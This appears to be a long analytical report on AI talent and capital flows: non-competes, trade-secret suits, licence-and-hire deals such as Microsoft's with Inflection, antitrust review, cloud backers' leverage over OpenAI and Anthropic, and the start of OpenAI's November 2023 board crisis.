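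In England a court will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses such clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had clauses lasting six months, and some senior researchers a year. DeepMind kept paying some of them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

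After a year of paid leave, a researcher knows few secrets that competitors haven't worked out, and she may have missed a generation of models. The restriction also hurts DeepMind, which pays people who aren't working and may lose good candidates to San Francisco, where they could later join a competitor without waiting.

### Suing over trade secrets

A company that can't stop a researcher from leaving can still sue if she takes trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Details of how an unreleased model was trained can qualify, but a researcher's general skill can't. To win against her new employer, the company normally has to show that the employer acquired or used the secret and knew, or should have known, that the secret was obtained through improper means.

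xAI could not show this. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the case in February 2026 and a revised version on 15 June, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate its secrets. Nor had it shown that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI can't file it again.

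The ruling shows how much an employer has to prove before it can hold a competitor responsible for what a recruit may have done. It doesn't establish that Li took nothing, and xAI had sued him separately in August 2025.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, accusing them of stealing trade secrets and luring away key staff, according to 智东西. Since California lets companies recruit each other's employees, Apple's case will presumably depend on what information, if any, the two former employees took and what OpenAI did with it.

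Companies that sue over trade secrets taken by departing employees do better when somebody has copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he left to start a company that Uber soon bought. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The know-how that engineers carry in memory, such as which experiments failed, is the hardest to replace, and it is also the hardest to protect in court because taking it leaves no such record.

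### How Microsoft hired Inflection's team

Recruiting people one at a time is slow, and they arrive without the colleagues who made them productive. A licence-and-hire deal, in which a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its team, avoids both problems. Microsoft made the best-documented one in March 2024, four months after it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

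Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection AI two years earlier with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company made a chatbot called Pi, designed to be friendly and emotionally perceptive, and trained the models behind it. Its investors, including Microsoft, had valued it at $4 billion, and Microsoft had also lent it money.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's employees, who numbered 70 according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal and described its parts in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The CMA removed the prices from the published text, but journalists obtained several of them.

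1. Microsoft made individual job offers. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft even hired somebody who had accepted a job at Inflection and not yet started.
2. It bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology for $620 million, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. "Non-exclusive" means that Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
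3. It paid a further $33 million for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It relaxed the terms of its loan to Inflection and increased the amount available. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* describes a $140 million credit line.
5. It agreed to lend some of the engineers back for a time, so that Inflection's new staff could keep its systems running.

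The licence gave Microsoft a model to sell, and Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The waiver probably mattered for a similar reason, because a chief executive who takes most of his staff to another company can expect his shareholders to sue.

Most of the $653 million went to Inflection, which used part of it to pay its investors. First-round investors were to receive $1.50 for each dollar they had invested, and second-round investors were to receive $1.10. Fast Company saw an internal document in which Inflection expected to pay $380 million to buy back equity. The published figures are hard to reconcile. Maginative puts the second round at $1.3 billion, and paying $1.10 for each of those dollars would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Inflection may have returned unspent cash,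 or the promise may have applied to only some investors. Maginative also reports that investors kept their shares, which doesn't fit well with a full buyback.

The employees' pay was extra. Suleyman was to receive a salary, bonuses and Microsoft shares that vest over ten years, much longer than usual. One person with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that the total cost was probably more than $1 billion.

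Inflection kept Pi, its technology and its legal independence, but it was no longer a frontier laboratory. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. Daily Maverick reported that it had more computing capacity than its small staff could use and sought a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave. In August 2024 it limited how many messages Pi's free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips, and prepared to let them export their conversations.

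### Other deals of the same kind

Amazon and Google soon made similar deals, and the sums grew. Google's deal with Windsurf split a working company in two. Windsurf made an AI coding tool and had annual revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers. The Korean journalist 이 reports in *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’* that OpenAI had been negotiating to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. When the talks collapsed in July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and its leading researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion for them and a licence. Three days later a competitor, Cognition, agreed to buy the product, the brand and the customer contracts, and took on the remaining staff.

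Meta's deal with Scale AI had a different legal form, because Meta bought shares. Asianet Newsable reports a 49% stake, and Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts the price at $15 billion.

Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, used the method in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running finished models. Groq is not a frontier laboratory, but its deal is the largest so far. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) gave the price as $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters put it at about $17 billion, according to Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Nvidia later paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, a developer of coding models, and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

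| Start-up and date | Hired by | Who moved | Reported price | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon | Co-founder David Luan and some researchers | Not disclosed | The company, which turned to AI for businesses |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some researchers | $2.7 billion, per The Wall Street Journal | The company and its chatbot app |
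| Covariant, August 2024 | Amazon | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | $380 million at first, per a whistleblower's complaint described in The Washington Post | The company, which sold software for warehouse robots |
| Scale AI, June 2025 | Meta | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and some staff | About $15 billion for 49% of the shares | The data-labelling business |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and leading researchers | $2.4 billion | Product, customers and other staff, which went to Cognition |
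| Groq, December 2025 | Nvidia | Chief executive, president and other key staff | $17 billion to $20 billion | The company and ownership of its chip designs |
| Poolside, reported September 2026 | Nvidia | 109 staff | $6 billion | Unclear |

Nvidia's payment to Poolside was about $55 million for each person it hired, compared with roughly $9 million for each of Inflection's 70 employees. Some of that money was for technology, so neither figure is a salary. But a buyer that mainly wanted the technology could license it without hiring the staff.

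### Whether hiring a team is a merger

In the United States, companies must notify the government before most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, then wait while officials decide whether to object. The underlying law, the Clayton Act, covers purchases of shares or assets. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* explains that a company that hires a founding team and licenses its technology does not formally buy either. US officials have generally treated an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology. They have generally not applied this to non-exclusive licences, which others can also obtain.

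Under UK law, the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had taken over an "enterprise", meaning some or all of the activities of a business, whatever the deal's legal form. Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people on the open market. Each recruit had chosen to resign from Inflection, the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and some staff had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned its products and could develop them as it liked. Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and said it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or for Pi's users or trademark.

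The CMA concluded that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by hiring the same number of engineers separately and licensing similar software, because the team arrived with established projects, shared know-how and a way of working together, and could continue developing consumer AI immediately. It also found that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. This fits what Jaravel and colleagues found about inventors.

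To review the deal, the CMA also needed a connection to the British market. It counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it judged that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy, and found that their combined share of chatbot web visits with Pi exceeded 25%. Pi added between zero and five percentage points, which was enough to meet the requirement. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Pi had very few British users, had struggled to keep them, and had features that competitors could easily copy.

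Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe (2024), warned that a vast number of companies might now have to work out whether hiring employees counted as a merger. The CMA's reasoning depends on continuity, though, so it is unlikely to cover a company that recruits a dozen people from different employers and more likely to cover one that takes most of a laboratory's staff. If OpenAI's employees had accepted Microsoft's offer in November 2023, the same reasoning could well have applied.

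Other European authorities agreed with the CMA on the principle but had less power to act. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the Inflection deal, but withdrew their requests after a court ruling in September 2024 limited such referrals. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority said that the deal was a merger, but that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to intervene.

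American officials later took a public interest in these deals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies used them to get around merger review. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that he saw no single rule for deciding when hiring becomes an acquisition. His fellow commissioner Mark Meador worried that companies might hire people mainly to keep them from rivals. The update also reports that in February 2026 a Texas court struck down a longer merger-notification form that the FTC had introduced. The longer form would have made little difference to deals that companies don't notify to the agency.

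The Justice Department started looking at Nvidia's deal with Groq soon after it was announced and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, PYMNTS reports. The Next Web says Nvidia has a straightforward defence because Groq still exists and can license its designs to anyone. Officials would have to argue that Groq can no longer compete as it did. The department is also reportedly investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. As of October 2026, neither inquiry was known to have led to a lawsuit.

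US courts might be able to intervene in these deals under existing law. David Wong argues in a Yale Law Journal comment, summarised in National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, that a start-up's leaders and core technical team can count as assets under the Clayton Act. The argument makes economic sense, but employees can resign, and a judge who undid a deal could not order them to return to their old jobs. Regulators would do better to act before the team moves, which they can't do unless companies have to notify them.

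### Who gains from these deals

Investors often do well from these deals. Inflection's investors got back more than they had put in, even though the company was struggling to attract users and lacked the money to keep up with larger laboratories. It might otherwise have failed slowly, with its researchers leaving one by one and its investors receiving little. Buyers also put the technology and the team to work quickly. Suleyman's group moved straight on to Copilot, and Google's recruits from Windsurf went to work on AI coding agents for its Gemini models. Founders may also be more willing to start a company if they know they can sell their team even when their product fails.

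These benefits depend on how badly the start-up was doing, and the case is much weaker for Windsurf, which had a growing business and a buyer willing to discuss $3 billion. Its remaining employees spent a weekend without their leaders before Cognition agreed to buy the company. Cognition said it would let all of them share in the proceeds and waive the usual waiting periods on their equity, but it didn't have to. At a start-up with no second buyer, staff who had accepted low salaries in exchange for shares could be left with shares worth very little. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by 이, fears that talented people will stop taking such risks if only founders and a few colleagues profit.

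These arrangements may also harm competition. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department to review them like other mergers, arguing that they further consolidate the industry and could raise prices and stifle innovation. The Inflection case offers limited support for this argument because the CMA found that Pi put little competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else. The Groq deal would be a better test because Groq sold an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

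Licence-and-hire deals also give founders a conflict of interest. In an ordinary sale, a founder usually gets the same price per share as other holders of the same class, and so has a reason to bargain for all of them. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer can pay the founder a larger salary and the company a smaller licence fee. Suleyman's pay at Microsoft partly reflected the size of his stake in Inflection, but neither company disclosed what he was paid. Employees who stayed at Inflection therefore can't tell whether the company received a fair price for losing him.

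## What the corporate backers supply and what they get in return

Inflection ran short of money and in effect sold its team to Microsoft. OpenAI had nearly run out of money several years earlier, when it was a non-profit funded by donations, but it stayed independent and found a large company to pay for its computing.

### How OpenAI came to need a backer

When OpenAI started in 2015, Musk, Reid Hoffman and other wealthy supporters together pledged $1 billion. Musk had argued for that figure, and Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which he promised to cover whatever the others did not provide. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

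In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and he withheld funding while they argued about it. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, but Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email from Musk, dated 20 September 2017, that confirms he threatened to stop paying. He told his co-founders that he would not fund OpenAI any further until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was giving them free money to create a start-up.

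Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, thinks Musk withdrew because he wanted control. The email is consistent with both that motive and Musk's own explanation. Altman later recalled that OpenAI soon had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. In early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and offered to run it himself. The other founders refused, and Musk left without making a large donation he had planned, Semafor reported.

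OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half of that. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm inside the non-profit that could pay investors a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about 20 times what donors had given in 2018, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Unlike the donor OpenAI had depended on before, who could stop paying whenever he liked, Microsoft had a contract to honour and an investment to protect. But OpenAI now also depended on Microsoft for all its computing.

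### Shares, credits and minimum purchases

The most detailed public account of such deals is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to provide information, including internal documents, which they did until September 2024. FTC staff redacted many names and prices, so readers often learn that one backer had a certain right but not which backer. The staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson dissented in part, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

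According to press reports collected by the FTC's staff, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Shares give a backer little leverage, because the laboratory keeps the cash even if the backer sells them, and Amazon and Google have no ordinary voting rights in Anthropic.

Unpaid instalments give a backer more power, as with Amazon's investment in OpenAI. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if the company met certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Amazon withheld the rest, Anthropic would have to raise the money elsewhere, and other investors would want to know why Amazon hadn't paid. Some companies in the FTC study had also considered that a backer might buy its laboratory outright.

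A backer can supply part of its investment as cloud credits, which a laboratory can spend only on the backer's own computing, not on salaries or a competitor's chips. The backers in the FTC study also gave discounts, some much larger than certain discounts they advertised. FTC staff could not tell how these compared with the discounts other large customers negotiated in private. If a laboratory paying 70% of the list price lost its discount, its bill would rise by 43%.

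Even when a backer pays cash, much of it comes back, because the deals required the laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on the backer's cloud. The FTC's staff call this circular spending. Suppose a backer invests I, the laboratory spends a fraction s of that on the backer's cloud, and the backer keeps a fraction m of those sales after costs. The investment's net cost is then I(1 − sm). With invented figures of I = $4 billion, s = 0.75 and m = 0.4, the backer gets $4 billion of shares for $2.8 billion. This assumes that the computers would otherwise have stood idle. If the backer could have sold the capacity to another customer at the same price, it gave up that profit and the shares cost it the full $4 billion. Cloud companies have been short of AI chips for several years, so the discount is often smaller than the formula gives.

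Minimum spending commitments make these sales predictable. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Such a commitment limits how the laboratory can use its future budget, because if it accepted a better offer from another cloud, it would have to pay both providers. The backer takes less risk than the size of its investment suggests. One backer noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its laboratory ran out of money. If the backer cancelled the contract, the laboratory would no longer owe the money, but it would lose the capacity.

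### Exclusivity, technology and customers

An exclusive supplier can do more harm than a large shareholder because its customer has no other supplier. Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies signed their agreement. If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off, moving to another cloud could have taken about as long. Even after an exclusivity clause expires, engineers may have to rewrite the software that runs the models before they can use another company's chips.

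At least one deal had a milder restriction. The laboratory could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on the backer's cloud, and could not keep a much better version for its direct customers. Without this restriction, the laboratory could have used its best models to draw customers away from the backer.

Several deals gave the backer a share of the laboratory's revenue. Because the share is of revenue, not profit, the laboratory owes it even in a year when it loses money. A backer entitled to 20% of $10 billion in revenue receives $2 billion, which an unprofitable laboratory may have to raise from other investors.

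Rights to a laboratory's technology protect the backer if the laboratory collapses, so the backer has less to fear from a quarrel. During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft had the people, compute and data to do it. If a laboratory could withdraw these rights, the backer's own products would suffer.

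A licence is more useful to a backer that also acquires some know-how. In at least one deal in the FTC study, employees could work inside the partner company, and one company described these placements as the main way of passing on technology. Another backer planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A third saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own model could compete. A backer can therefore gain some of the tacit knowledge that usually moves when researchers change employers, even if no one leaves their job.

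Board observers, who attend meetings but cannot vote, matter less than these rights. Microsoft gained an observer seat at OpenAI after November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership. It said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI. Backers can learn what a laboratory is doing without a seat. One backer in the FTC study received its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and another called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future computing needs.

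Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces, and it pays for that access. According to Tom's Hardware, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, but 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The difference is about $3.1 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion, though some of that went to Anthropic's own marketing. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, some customers would presumably switch to another model in its marketplace to avoid setting up a new supplier.

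### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

The UK's CMA spent more than a year considering whether all these rights amounted to control of OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger. UK law distinguishes several levels of control. Material influence lets a company affect another's policy, while de facto control lets it determine that policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. Moving up from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

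The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. It considered Microsoft's part in Altman's return in 2023 and noted that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Because there was no new merger to review, the CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

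That influence has since weakened. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute for a right of first refusal, which let it match other suppliers' offers for new capacity. It gave up that right in the restructuring of October 2025. In return it received its stake of roughly 27% in the new company, worth about $135 billion at the time, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it.

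The companies amended these terms in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, although it normally has to offer them on Microsoft's first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and these payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. Microsoft has a large financial interest in OpenAI but can no longer stop it from buying compute elsewhere.

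OpenAI had meanwhile found other backers. In February 2026 Nvidia and SoftBank each promised it $30 billion, and Amazon promised $50 billion, most of it conditional. OpenAI had signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon three months earlier, and it now agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon over eight years. It also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips, which compete with Nvidia's, so Amazon gains a major customer for them. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, its investment will equal a little over a third of what OpenAI has promised to spend with it.

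Nvidia gains in a similar way, because OpenAI also committed to using large amounts of capacity built on Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's firm commitment was much smaller than the plan it discussed in September 2025, which was to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, mainly supplies money. It is less able than Amazon or Nvidia to interrupt OpenAI's work, but OpenAI would find it hard to replace such a large investor at short notice.

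### Who Anthropic has promised to pay

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown by supplier of the $895.4 billion of purchases and leases in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the terms of several of the contracts, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw.

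| Supplier | Commitment | Share of $895.4 billion | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | 18% | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | 14% | Anthropic pays any shortfall if it uses less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | 13% | Cancellable from March with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | 12% | Anthropic pays any shortfall if it uses less |
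| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 | 5% | Cancellable only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion, to 2033 | 5% | Rental of Nvidia chips |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion, to 2034 | 5% | Rental of Nvidia chips |
| Everyone else | About $252 billion | 28% | Various |

The four largest suppliers account for 57% of the total, counting the full SpaceX contract. Anthropic can cancel that contract, and if it is excluded, the other three account for 51% of the remaining total.

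These figures understate how much Anthropic relies on Google. Broadcom supplies Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, so its contract should be counted with Google's, and together they make up 32% of the total. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Including them raises the combined share to roughly 40%. Anthropic may use some of the Google contract for other services, but no other company's technology seems likely to account for so much of its future capacity.

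Anthropic warned investors that the incentives of Google, Amazon and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own because they also sell competing models, CNA reports. SpaceX, another competitor, told investors that it has enough capacity for both its own models and its contracts with other companies, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. If that estimate is wrong, SpaceX would decide whose work has to wait. If SpaceX has the same right to cancel as Anthropic, Musk could take the capacity away in 90 days.

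### Why the published totals differ

In the autumn of 2026, the press put Anthropic's total commitments at anywhere from $417 billion to $901 billion. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each total includes.

Reuters' September figure of $518 billion covered six partners. One can reconstruct it by adding the minimum payments to Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion), the Broadcom leases ($161.2 billion), the most that Anthropic might pay Musk's xAI ($84.5 billion) and $20 billion for AMD chips. The sum is $518.2 billion. The first four contracts make up 80% of it, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

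A month later MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, in IBTimes UK, points out that this figure combines commitments with spending that may never happen. MarketWatch probably added the newer contracts with Nscale and Lambda, the larger ones with Microsoft and SpaceX, and the upper estimate of $150 billion for future Google chips. These and the other contracts come to $807 billion when Google's minimum is counted as $114.5 billion, as in the October filing.

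According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Fortune got its range of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the future Google chips to $417 billion of agreements. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic signed most of its largest deals in 2026 and had only $55 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Leases could explain some of the difference.

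Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use, although the company may not have to pay all of it. About $213.8 billion depends on cancellation rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, leaving $681.6 billion that does not. A filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic left out the future Google chips and more than $20 billion expected for AMD because those deals have no fixed price. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

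Anthropic's bill also rises steeply. On the 2 November figures, it owes $69.8 billion in the first year and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, or an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

### What the backers stand to lose

Suppliers have started to help finance their own sales. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount still owed. For example, if $40 billion were still owed and the equipment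 sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to $29 billion (72.5% of $40 billion), and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could lose at most about $43 billion.

Under an earlier deal, Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The normal interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $10 billion of notes would buy shares worth about $11.8 billion. Broadcom would get its best terms when Anthropic was least able to refuse them, but it would also be lending to a customer in trouble.

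Gil Luria, an analyst cited by UA.News, says such guarantees may be the only way for Broadcom to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its customers. But Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes that Google's chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. The equipment would therefore probably fetch a low price just when Broadcom's guarantee came due.

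Cloud companies have similar problems with their order books. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had about $625 billion of signed contracts yet to fulfil, and roughly 45% of that came from OpenAI. Oracle was even more exposed. Its five-year contract with OpenAI, which Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) puts at $300 billion, was equivalent to about two-thirds of the $455 billion order book it reported in September 2025. SpaceX expects $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic until May 2029 under a deal it disclosed before its listing, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*.

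A laboratory's fortunes also affect its backers' profits. When Anthropic's valuation nearly tripled to $183 billion in September 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion that quarter. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Alphabet recorded $10.7 billion from its investments, in part because of Anthropic. Microsoft accounted for its stake in OpenAI differently and had to deduct a share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the same quarter. Amazon and Google now each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so a 30% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $30 billion on paper.

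Even so, a backer could withstand a dispute more easily than the laboratory could. Amazon's contract with Anthropic is worth about $11 billion a year on average, less than a tenth of Amazon's annual cloud revenue. In a May 2026 funding announcement published by GIC, the Singaporean investment fund, Anthropic still described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. If the two companies parted, Anthropic would immediately lose much of its working capacity, while Amazon's lost revenue would be spread over several years.

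### Whether several backers are safer than one

Having more suppliers makes a laboratory less likely to lose all its computing, but does not by itself reduce the amount it can expect to lose. If every supplier has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year, a laboratory with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything. With four equal suppliers who decide independently, that chance falls to about one in 160,000. The chance that at least one cuts it off rises to 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), but the laboratory would then usually lose only a quarter of its capacity. The expected loss is 5% of capacity in both cases.

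A laboratory with several suppliers has less to fear from any one supplier's threats, provided that it can move its work. Anthropic has built software that distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But it has little spare capacity, since customers already want more computing than it can supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity, at considerably higher prices than in its long-term contracts. If a supplier withdrew, Anthropic would therefore lose customers or pay much more for computing, but it would probably stay in business.

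OpenAI's experience suggests that having alternative suppliers reduces a backer's power over a lab. OpenAI moved from an exclusive contract with Microsoft to one that gave Microsoft a right of first refusal, and then to a free choice of suppliers, while signing large deals with Oracle, Amazon and others. Microsoft may have agreed partly because it did not want to build so many data centres for one customer, so OpenAI's bargaining power may not fully explain the change. The change was also expensive for OpenAI, which promised Microsoft $250 billion of purchases in the same agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal.

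Having several backers protects a laboratory much less when the same event hits all of them. A war over Taiwan would interrupt chip supplies to Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and a general fall in AI investment would make all three more cautious about lending, but the laboratory would still owe them money. Finding a better deal with Amazon doesn't allow Anthropic to reduce its payments to Google, so each new contract makes it less dependent on any one supplier's capacity but more dependent on its own growth to cover the payments.

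Anthropic told investors that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. But its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale, nearly a quarter of the $107.3 billion that The Tech Portal reports for the listing and private sale combined.

The company is also trying to rely less on clouds that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other firms will provide the buildings and power and operate the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. This should make it easier to replace Amazon or Microsoft as a host. But Anthropic's largest leases are with Broadcom, for chips that Google designed, so Google would keep much of its leverage over Anthropic even if none of those chips ran in a Google data centre.

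## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, which still supplied all of the company's computing. The directors had the legal power to do this, but within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board.

### The dismissal

The non-profit that still controlled OpenAI had no shareholders, so neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote out its directors. The board had six members, any four of whom could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, who held no shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

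Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said in an October 2025 deposition (sworn pretrial testimony), excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. That happened after several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

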